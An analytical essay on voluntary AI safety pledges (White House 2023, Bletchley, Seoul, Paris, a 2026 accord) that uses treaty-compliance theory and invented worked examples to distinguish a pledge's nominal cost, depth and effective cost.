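# Nominal and Effective Cost of Voluntary AI Commitments

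## What AI companies have promised, and what it means for a promise to cost something

Voluntary AI commitments, or pledges, are public promises that AI companies make, often to a government, and that no law requires them to keep. Since 2023 the largest developers have promised, among other things, to cooperate with governments on testing their models, to mark the images and sound their systems generate, and to publish what those systems can do. Governments turned to pledges when they had few laws on AI, and the first American set was to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

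A promise can cost a company much more or less than its wording suggests. A lengthy promise may only commit the company to what it already does, while a company that signs a short, friendly pledge to cooperate may find two years later that a government agency expects weeks of access to every new model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it is changing nothing.

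### The main pledges

On 21 July 2023, at the Biden administration's request, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They agreed to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and visual content, and to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. The last two commitments were to research societal risks and to use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.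 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. As Wang and colleagues point out, the White House attached no penalty and created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

The first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, produced a testing arrangement on 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants were ten countries, the European Union, and the developers Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that external tests take place, before and after release. Britain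 launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to build the capacity for such tests. The UK government (2023) announced the arrangement to the press as a "ground-breaking plan", but no company committed in the statement to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and the statement contains no penalty for a company that declines.

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies went further on paper. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The list included Korean, Chinese and Emirati firms as well as American ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, that would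 set thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. These commitments are also voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them.

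On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models: internal monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It imposes no penalties and designates no agency to supervise compliance, as the National Law Review notes, and the companies need not publish the audits. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers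 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They said only that they "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the same January date.

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not disclose the document (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 9 November six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

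### Cost compared with what?

When a company that has signed a pledge publishes a safety report, it pays people to run the tests and write the report. That spending is a cost of the pledge only if the company would not have published the report anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether a pledge changed a company's conduct.

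A little notation keeps the possible comparisons apart. Let C(x) be the cost to a company of some course of conduct x, counting everything it gives up, in money or otherwise. Four courses of conduct matter. The first, 0, is to do nothing on the subject of the pledge; t is the least costly conduct that would satisfy the text; b is the baseline, what the company would have done if it had never made the pledge; and a is what the company actually does. Then:

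```
nominal cost   = C(t) − C(0)
depth          = C(t) − C(b), or 0 if the baseline already meets the text
effective cost = C(a) − C(b)
```

Nominal cost is what the wording alone seems to demand compared with doing nothing. A reader can estimate it from the text without knowing anything else about the company. Depth is how far the pledge requires the company to depart from its baseline, a sense taken from a 1996 article on treaties by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Effective cost is what the company actually gave up because of the pledge. Compliance is the match between a and t. It does not depend on the baseline, so a company can comply fully without having changed anything.

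For a company whose baseline does not go beyond the text, the three quantities fit together in one line of arithmetic:

```
effective cost = nominal cost − [C(b) − C(0)] − [C(t) − C(a)]
```

The first bracket is what the company would have spent anyway. The second is what it saved by falling short of the commitment's text. If the company does more than the text requires, the second bracket is negative and the effective cost is higher than the depth. A commitment with a high nominal cost can therefore have no effective cost, either because the company would have done the work anyway or because it didn't do the work.

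The baseline, b, is difficult to estimate because nobody observes it. It is what the company would have done without the pledge as the technology, its rivals and the law continued to change, so its conduct on the day before it signed is a poor substitute. A company that had no testing team in 2023 might well have hired one by 2025 for its own reasons. In the 2023 text, the companies give one such reason when they say they "understand that robust red-teaming is essential for building successful products". If they meant it, their baseline included a good deal of red-teaming.

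The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a promise cost anything even when the dates are known. One of the 2023 commitments was to establish or join such a forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched theirs five days after the White House announcement, and Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* described this as "lending weight to the voluntary commitments". Four companies can hardly design a joint organisation in five days, so they must have been working on it before they signed. They may have been planning to build the forum anyway, in which case the promise cost nothing. They could equally have built it because they knew the promise was coming, in which case the promise affected what they did before it was announced.

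Earlier pledges make it harder to set a baseline for later ones. In one paragraph of the Seoul text, the companies affirm a list of practices that follows the eight White House commitments almost item by item. Nine of the sixteen Seoul companies had already accepted those commitments. The paragraph had little or no depth for a company that was keeping its earlier promise, because the company already followed the practices, but it had as much depth as a new promise for a company that had let the earlier one lapse.

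### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented, in arbitrary units, and C(0) is 0 throughout.

| Pledge (invented) | C(t) | C(b) | C(a) | Nominal cost | Depth | Effective cost | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report with every new model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Full |
| Give a government agency access to models before release | 10 as read at signing, 60 as later applied | 0 | 60 | 10 | 10 as read at signing, 60 as later applied | 60 | Full |
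| Pause development if a model crosses a risk threshold | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | None |

The publishing pledge restates what the company already does. A reader of the text would estimate its cost at 100 and an inspector would find full compliance, yet the pledge changed nothing the company did. A pledge with no depth when a company signs it can still gain some later, if the company's other reasons for good conduct weaken. Suppose that after two years competition increases, and without the pledge the company would cut its reports down to a summary that costs 20. If it keeps publishing in full because it promised to, the pledge now has a depth of 80 and an effective cost of 80.

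The wording of the access pledge stays the same, but its application changes. At signing, the company expects a few days of testing on a finished product, at a cost of 10. The agency later asks for earlier access, more engineering help and more time, and the company agrees. The nominal cost remains 10 because it depends only on the wording, but keeping the promise now costs 60. The company would have given no access without the pledge, so the effective cost is the full 60. Of the three pledges, this one seemed to cost the least, and it is the only one with any effective cost.

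The pause pledge looks ten times as expensive as the publishing pledge. But when a model crosses the threshold, the company carries on, so the pause pledge's effective cost is zero. Full compliance with the publishing pledge and complete non-compliance with the pause pledge therefore have the same effective cost. This assumes that the company faces no penalty for breaking its pledge. If customers left over the breach, or a court awarded damages, at a cost of 200, then C(a) and the effective cost would both be 200, even though the company hadn't kept the pledge.

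The expected cost of a conditional promise also depends on whether the condition has been met. The figure of 1,000 applies once a model has crossed the threshold. A company that put the chance of this at 1 in 100 when it signed would have seen an expected cost of 10, even if it fully intended to keep its word. While no model is near the threshold, the pledge does not require a pause, so companies can neither keep nor break that part of it. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case is conditional in this way, which may help to explain how sixteen competitors could agree to it.

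### The forms that cost takes

The invented units obscure how different the real costs are from one another. Staff and computing are the simplest. Red-teaming takes specialists in subjects such as biology and computer security, and the 2026 accord calls for both an internal team and an outside auditor. Tests also occupy processors that the company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. A finance department can budget for these costs in advance, unlike most of the costs described below.

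Delay can be much more expensive. A finished model earns nothing while it waits for a test to end, and a rival may release first. The pressure to release early can be very strong, as the National Law Review observes, and it remains even when a test has found a problem that nobody has fixed yet. The cost of a week's delay depends on the state of the competition, so a clause about testing before release can become more expensive even if its wording stays the same.

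A company can lose customers if a safeguard makes its product slower, more restrictive or less pleasant to use. Hardly any will leave if every competitor adopts the same safeguard, but more will if they can switch to a product without it. The absence of Google and Meta from the Paris Call could therefore matter to the companies that did sign.

Openness can expose secrets, since an outside tester may learn how a model works and a published account of security measures may help a thief. The Seoul text therefore lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Wang and colleagues also accept that a company may have security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. Such exceptions lower the nominal cost of a disclosure pledge by an amount that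 depends largely on how the company interprets them.

A company can face legal liability over a pledge even though none of the pledges carries its own penalty. American consumer law forbids deceptive commercial practices, so a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may face a legal claim. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation followed a series of security breaches by AI agents, and nothing public ties it to a broken pledge. Still, a company's lawyers have reason to treat a specific public promise as a legal risk that a vague one would not create.

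The last form of cost is that a company that lets a government test its model may supply the evidence for restricting it. In the Bletchley statement, governments planned to share test results, where they safely could, with other countries where the model would be deployed, and they reserved their powers to protect their citizens against critical risks. One bad result could therefore close several markets to the company. A company that skips the test avoids this risk, at least until something goes wrong in public, and one that allows only a perfunctory test runs little risk. The risk is greatest for a company that allows a thorough test, which is the most likely to find something a government would act on.

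## Why the wording and the cost of an agreement come apart

In the 1990s, political scientists and international lawyers argued about treaties much as people now argue about AI pledges. Governments seemed to keep most of the treaties they signed, although hardly anyone punished them for breaking one. The managerial school of scholars concluded that agreements between states can work without punishment, and that clearer rules, technical help and open information would improve them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but argued that governments often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so they need no threat of punishment to comply.

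### Treaties that require little

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who has cut spending on music wants to know whether the cuts did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that kept its budget. She counts the mistakes, finds about the same small number in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, Haydn rather than Mahler or Stravinsky, to avoid embarrassing themselves. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn very little about the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes.

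Governments can choose from an unlimited range of possible treaty texts, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance could mean that governments would keep any treaty, however demanding, or that they only sign the easy ones. A company's perfect record on pledges that it helped to word could likewise have either explanation.

Downs and colleagues use the idea of depth to account for difficulty. Ideally, a treaty's depth would be the share it captures of the benefits perfect cooperation could bring. Since nobody knows what those benefits would be, Downs and colleagues instead measure how far the treaty requires states to depart from a baseline. For a treaty on tariffs or pollution, this is the required reduction from the level that would exist without the treaty.

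A treaty may achieve a depth quite different from the one it requires, because governments can do less or more than the text requires. Downs and colleagues use the required depth, since observers judge compliance against the text. In the terms used above for pledges, required depth corresponds to depth, and achieved depth corresponds to effective cost.

Either measure needs an estimate of the baseline. Downs and colleagues suggest using conditions on the day of signing or a projection from the yearly rate of change before signing, and they call both estimates "obviously quite crude". Comparing the depth of treaties on different subjects can also mislead. If a problem leaves little room for cooperation, even a treaty that achieves nearly all the cooperation possible will look shallow.

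Using these crude estimates, Downs and colleagues find many shallow treaties. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had under construction. A later agreement, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the emissions cuts under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came before ratification. Downs and colleagues quote James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol formalized reductions that polluters were already willing to make.

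Downs and colleagues' theory has a harder time explaining the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War. START, for example, cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such deep agreements exist, but they doubt that START was as deep as it appears. Its depth depends on how many weapons the Soviet Union would have built without it, and any projection of that number assumes a political system that had ceased to exist. The doubt is reasonable, but a sceptic can easily protect the theory this way whenever a demanding promise holds without punishment, by saying that the signatory would have done the same anyway. Critics of AI pledges can make the same argument.

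### A model of tariff cuts

Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries to explain why governments would avoid deep treaties. Each country charges a tariff on the other's goods, and without an agreement both tariffs are 100 per cent. The countries face a prisoners' dilemma, because both would gain from a joint cut but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts.

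Suppose the two countries agree to cut their tariffs by the same percentage. A country that cheats enjoys the other's low tariff for one period while it goes on protecting its own industries. The other country then goes back to its old tariff for n periods, and during that time neither country gets the benefit of the treaty. Cheating does not pay as long as:

```
extra gain from cheating once  ≤  benefit of the treaty per period × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)
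```

Here δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives a period later. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. For a two-period punishment, the sum in brackets is 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85. For a permanent punishment, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19.

In the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds only if countries punish cheating by returning to the old tariffs for at least two periods. One period is too short, so cheating once must be worth between 0.95 and 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period. The deepest cut that this kind of punishment can sustain is 37.19 per cent, and only if the return to the old tariffs is permanent. At that depth, cheating once is worth as much as 19 periods of the treaty's benefit.

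As a treaty requires deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. With the approximate utility function that Downs and colleagues give in an appendix, the benefit of a small cut rises roughly in proportion to the cut, while the extra gain from cheating rises with its square. Doubling a small cut therefore roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the temptation. Shallow treaties can thus survive with very little enforcement, and their survival is poor evidence that deeper ones would too.

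Without punishment, the right-hand side of the condition is zero and even a small cut won't hold. Applied literally to AI pledges, which carry no penalties of their own, the model predicts that companies will keep only the promises that cost them nothing. But a penalty doesn't have to be written into the agreement. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) counts anything that makes a breach less attractive as enforcement, including a withheld loan, exclusion from another agreement or the mere expectation of retaliation. A company might similarly fear losing a government contract or facing a new law. Rare punishment is also weak evidence that enforcement is missing, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

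### Evidence from environmental treaties

If the theory is right, deeper treaties should have stronger enforcement. Downs and two colleagues tested this on fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Another five were too vague to classify, with phrases such as "appropriate action". The remaining ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and enforcement, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

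That correlation is strong, but the coding limits what it can prove. The depth score measures how far states' behaviour had changed between the signing of an agreement and recent published accounts of its effects. It therefore measures the depth achieved, and it includes any change that cheaper technology would have brought without the treaty. A simpler explanation is also possible. If sanctions make governments behave better, treaties with sanctions will show more change even when their texts are no more demanding. The correlation therefore cannot distinguish the theory that deep promises need enforcement from the simpler theory that enforcement works, though it is some evidence against the view that enforcement is irrelevant.

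Downs calls such data a small first step. A cleaner test would compare many deep treaties that differ only in enforcement, but governments seldom write deep treaties without it.

Depth may also suffer when negotiators want everyone to sign. Downs and colleagues cite a plan to protect the Mediterranean that won consensus because its drafters removed every meaningful restriction on dumping. Pollution then increased. They suspect that large agreements tend to be shallow for this reason, but they say nobody knows whether states must choose between depth and breadth. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a working paper that takes up their challenge, assumes that governments can avoid the choice by adjusting a treaty's design. A long list of signatories is therefore a reason to look closely at a pledge's clauses, but it doesn't show that the clauses are weak.

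### Why a broken promise may have been sincere

There is a substantial case for the managerial school. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this assumption, but they say the same of the opposite view, that governments keep treaties only when it suits them.

They give several reasons for their assumption. Working out the costs and benefits of every decision takes time and money, so organisations mostly follow the rules they already have. Once officials have written a treaty into their procedures, anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the rest. Negotiation can also change what a government wants, because its departments have to study the problem and may discover interests they did not know they had. Something similar could happen inside an AI company. The head of the testing team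 can cite a public promise to test models when asking for a larger budget, so the company may spend more than it otherwise would, even if no outsider threatens it.

Chayes and Chayes then argue that most breaches result from ambiguous texts, a lack of capacity to do what the treaty requires, or social or economic changes after signing, rather than from a deliberate choice. All three causes have counterparts in AI. Honest people can disagree about whether a new model is "significant" enough to require a report. A small developer may lack the specialists to test for biological risks, and a method of marking images that worked when a company made its promise may fail against newer editing tools. Punishment would do little good in such cases. Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty needs only a level of compliance that its parties find acceptable, not strict compliance from everyone.

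A company may fail to meet a pledge it meant to keep, even after spending money on it. For example, a company that works for a year on a watermark that fails has still paid for that work, even though it has complied with very little of its pledge.

Downs replies that ambiguity and incapacity can be choices. Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because they cannot agree on its meaning, and a government that wants to break the rule can later claim to have misunderstood it. A government's capacity also depends partly on how much it decides to spend. His argument suggests a test. Parties that simply misunderstood a term should be glad to clarify it once someone points out the problem, while parties that needed the vagueness to reach agreement will resist. Observers can apply this test to an AI pledge by noting how the company responds when someone asks which models the pledge covers.

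Innocent and deliberate breaches can occur under the same treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited fortifications in the Pacific but did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so some of the disputes about Japanese-held islands may have been honest. But the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced, and vagueness of that kind does not explain the difference.

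Both schools also cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet nearly all owners installed them. The managerial school credits the rule's design and transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem right. A certificate is far easier to check than a discharge in mid-ocean, but owners cared about it because ports could detain ships that lacked one.

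### What a compliance rate leaves out

After this debate, many researchers lost faith in compliance as a measure of what agreements do. *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior* (Putnam, 2020), a draft book chapter, describes three cases in which the compliance rate does not show how much behaviour changed. A state can comply without changing anything, as Downs and colleagues had argued. A state with a bad record can improve a great deal and still fall short of the required standard, and a state well above the standard can get worse without breaching it. Some scholars therefore wanted to leave compliance to the lawyers and study behaviour directly.

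A commitment can also change behaviour without achieving its aim. Chayes and Chayes mention the international whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. A pledge can likewise cost a company a lot and do nothing for safety, so effective cost does not measure benefit.

Putnam thinks that abandoning the concept of compliance goes too far, since nobody can study how a rule affects conduct without some idea of what would count as following it. But she argues that the text of a rule doesn't settle this permanently, contrary to a common assumption. Someone always has to interpret how a general rule applies to a particular case, and the people who use the rule may argue for whichever reading suits them. Courts, officials and other observers then accept some readings and reject others, which can move the line between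 compliance and breach. The least costly conduct that satisfies a pledge's text may therefore change after signing, even if the wording doesn't.

### Promises as signals

Promises also affect what people believe about the company that makes them. A company can announce that it will test its models carefully whether or not it intends to. The announcement helps outsiders tell sincere companies from insincere ones only if the insincere ones would find it too expensive to make.

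In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by spending money upfront that it cannot recover, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands with a public promise that costs little at first but will damage it politically if it backs down.

Most AI pledges are attempts to bind the companies that sign them, and a simple calculation shows when they succeed. Let B be what a company gains if people believe its promise, p the penalty if outsiders catch it breaking the promise, and q the chance that they catch a breach. A company that does not intend to keep the promise will still sign if B is greater than q × p. Suppose that B is 20 and p is 100, in invented units. If outsiders catch one breach in ten, the expected penalty is 10 and the insincere company signs. If they catch half, the expected penalty is 50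 and it does not sign, so a signature is now evidence that a company intends to keep its promise. Monitoring a pledge therefore makes a signature more informative, even if the wording and the penalty stay the same.

A company that already does what the pledge requires bears no extra effective cost at either detection rate. Its signature can still be good evidence of its intentions, because only a company that had to fake its conduct would face the penalty. A company may also bear a high cost for a pledge it signed without much thought, and that cost is weak evidence of what it intended when it signed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the underlying property "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

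Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in a 2023 policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They divided costly signals into four kinds according to when the sender incurs the cost.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, public promises to test models |
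| Sunk costs | From the start | Licensing and registration requirements, large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later actions can offset the expense | Investment in models that people can interpret, commitments to help develop AI investment standards |

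The brief defines a costly signal as one that costs the sender something if it breaks its promise. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender has already incurred sunk costs and doesn't recover them by keeping its word. For AI pledges, the distinction between one-time and recurring costs is more useful. A company that promises to let a government test its models incurs a new cost with every model, even though the promise may look like a single act at signing. CSET also warns that signals can be costly by accident, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

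### How a demanding text can cost nothing

Taken together, these theories suggest four ways in which a pledge that reads as demanding can leave a company no worse off.

- It restates what the company already does, like the invented publishing pledge above. Polluters had likewise made most of their cuts before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.
- Its scope clause leaves out the expensive cases. The missile freeze of 1972 covered launchers on land but let both sides add missiles on submarines. In AI, the 2023 promise to help users recognise generated content covers sound and images but not text.
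- Its condition never comes about, as when no model reaches the threshold for a pause. Under the Seoul commitments each company sets out its own thresholds and so has some influence over whether a model ever reaches them.
- The company does not keep it, and nobody penalises the breach. States made ambitious agreements under eleven international fisheries commissions but had little reason to make their fishermen obey, since they expected other states to ignore the rules.

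Only the broken promise would show up in a compliance record.

### How a cheap text can become costly

A pledge that costs little when it is signed can become costly in four other ways without any change to its wording.

- More capable models raise the stakes. The required conduct stays the same, but the company gives up more by doing it. Early access to a simple chatbot exposes little of value, whereas early access to a model that can find flaws in other people's software exposes a great deal.
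- Commercial incentives pull the baseline away from the text. Downs and colleagues saw signs of this in the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which came under strain as the weapons became relatively cheaper to build. The publishing pledge in the worked example gained depth in the same way, once competition gave the company a reason to publish less.
- Someone else gains the power to interpret the text. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country could complain about a measure that harmed its expected benefits even if the measure broke no rule. For decades this mattered less than it might have, because the losing side could veto a ruling. The World Trade Organization abolished the veto, so that rulings now take effect unless every member objects. A company that promises to cooperate with a testing agency may similarly find that the agency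 decides how much cooperation is enough.
- Law attaches to the promise. European integration became harder to resist once European law entered the domestic law of member states. For AI pledges, one route is the consumer law on deceptive practices described above.

How law affects the cost of a pledge depends on what the law covers. If a court punishes a company for breaking its own pledge, the penalty is a cost of the pledge. If a legislature makes the same conduct compulsory for every developer, the pledge may stop costing anything, because the company would have to comply even without it.

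Costs can also fall after signing. American chemical companies developed substitutes for the gases that damage the ozone layer, which gave them a strong reason to lobby for the Montreal Protocol instead of against it. Better testing software could also lower the cost of a pledge to evaluate models by making the evaluations quick and cheap.

Signatories can foresee some of these changes and protect themselves. Downs explains the GATT's weak penalties this way. Politicians generally wanted free trade, but they knew that in a severe recession they might badly want to protect some industry, and they could not predict when. They therefore accepted penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to bear in an emergency. An exception for confidential information in an AI pledge may serve the same purpose, even if the company intends to publish in ordinary circumstances.

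### Where companies differ from states

Downs and colleagues wrote about governments that have no authority above them. AI companies, however, answer to governments that can pass laws, award contracts and prosecute. A company may therefore sign a pledge to try to avoid regulation. If it would otherwise have faced a strict law, its baseline includes the cost of obeying that law, so a pledge that prevents the law could have a negative effective cost. The company would do more than it did before signing but spend less than it would have under the law.

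Retaliation also works differently than in the tariff model, where each country can hurt a cheat by going back to its old tariff. A government that receives a safety promise has no matching concession to withdraw, so it has to punish a breach some other way. Rival companies could respond by dropping their own safeguards, which would take away the cheat's advantage but expose the public to more risk. Competition law limits how far rivals can agree on a subtler response.

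The discount factor of 0.95 may be much too high for companies in a race. If a company expects whoever releases a powerful model first to dominate the market, it will care less about later periods. At a discount factor of 0.8, even a permanent punishment is equivalent to losing only four periods of the agreement's benefit, compared with 19 in the original model. At 0.5, it is equivalent to losing one period, and even the 5 per cent tariff cut might not hold.

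The managerial argument about routine fits some companies better than others. A large firm with a legal department and formal release procedures may keep a promise for much the same reasons as a ministry. A young company whose staff and priorities change every few months has fewer established routines to support a pledge, and the people who negotiated it may have left by the time it becomes burdensome.

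A tariff cut is a percentage, so its depth is comparatively easy to express. Downs notes that depth can be impossible to estimate when an agreement requires a change in kind, and he gives the example of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Most AI pledges are more like the hotline than the tariff cut. A promise to cooperate with testers has no natural unit, so we can often use the theory to tell whether the promise has become more or less costly, but not by how much.

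## What the wording alone can show

Anyone can read a pledge on the day companies sign it, whereas evidence about their conduct takes years to build up. It would help to know how much a careful reader can learn about a pledge's depth from the text alone. Depth is C(t) − C(b) in the notation above, and a reader of the text can estimate only C(t), the cost of the cheapest compliance, not C(b), the cost of the baseline. As long as the baseline costs the company at least as much as doing nothing, the depth must lie within a range:

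```
0 ≤ depth ≤ nominal cost
```

If the cheapest way to keep a promise costs 5 units, its depth is at most 5, whatever the company had been planning. At 500 units, the depth could be anything from 0 to 500, depending on those plans. In principle, a reader can therefore establish from the text alone that a pledge is shallow, but would need to know the company's plans to establish that it is deep. The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026 are short enough to check for shallow pledges clause by clause.

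### Which models the 2023 commitments cover

Where the White House commitments of July 2023 mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. By definition, nobody had released a more powerful model when the seven companies signed. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist pointed out that the clause left out every future model no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently also specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth.

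The scope clause limits five of the eight commitments, which are also the more demanding ones: red-teaming, the security of model weights, public reports, rewards for reporting flaws and the marking of generated content. The other three apply whatever models a company makes, but they are vaguer about what the company must do. They cover information sharing, research on societal risks and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

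The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day a company releases a new model. On the first reading, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, which developers have long since surpassed, so the commitments now cover nearly every major model the signatories release. On the second, they cover only models more powerful than any already released, and a company whose models are always slightly behind the leader's never has to test or report on any of them. The list of named models favours the fixed date but doesn't settle the matter. The text also gives no measure of being "overall more powerful", so it is unclear whether the commitments cover a new model that is better at programming and worse at something else.

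The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a different clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold at "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose, with invented scores, that the best model in the industry scores 100 and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company's next model scores 75, the September clause covers it and the July clause doesn't. For the company that leads the industry, the two clauses are nearly equivalent. A reader therefore needs to know how a company ranks among its rivals to tell which clause is stricter for it, and neither document gives that ranking.

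The September text also adds the phrase "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" to two sentences. This does little to weaken the commitments, because neither sentence required anything in July. In the red-teaming commitment, the phrase qualifies what the companies "understand" about testing, not what they promise to do. In the information-sharing commitment, it qualifies what an industry forum "can" facilitate. The phrase could be a serious loophole in a sentence that did require something, since a company can choose what contracts it signs.

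In July the companies promised to give significant attention to a list of dangers that includes biological and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. In September they added a shorter but more important qualification, promising this only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This lets a maker of image software skip the biology tests, which seems sensible. But each company decides for itself what is relevant, so it could decide that its chatbot is too weak to be dangerous without testing it.

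### The cheapest way to comply

The verbs in a pledge affect how little a company can do and still keep it. An outsider can check whether a company has published a report or established a prize. Checking whether it has worked toward something or prioritised it is much harder, because almost any effort will do. The headings of the 2023 commitments can mislead, since the sentences below them are sometimes more definite and sometimes less. The last column of this table gives a deliberately ungenerous reading of each July commitment.

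| Commitment | Operative words | Only models in scope? | Cheapest conduct that arguably complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" | Yes | Tests of the company's own design, with some outside experts |
| Information sharing | "Establish or join a forum or mechanism" | No | Joining a forum and adopting some shared standards |
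| Security of weights | Treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property" | Yes | The protection the company gives its other valuable secrets |
| Reporting of flaws | Set up bounties, contests or prizes, or use "existing bug bounty programs" | Yes | Adding AI systems to a programme the company already runs |
| Marking of content | "Develop robust mechanisms" | Yes | A mark or provenance record for sound and images, and a tool to detect it |
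| Public reports | "Publish reports" | Yes | A brief report on each significant release |
| Research on societal risks | "Commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | No | Some research and staff in the area |
| Society's greatest challenges | "Support research and development" | No | Support for a few suitable projects |

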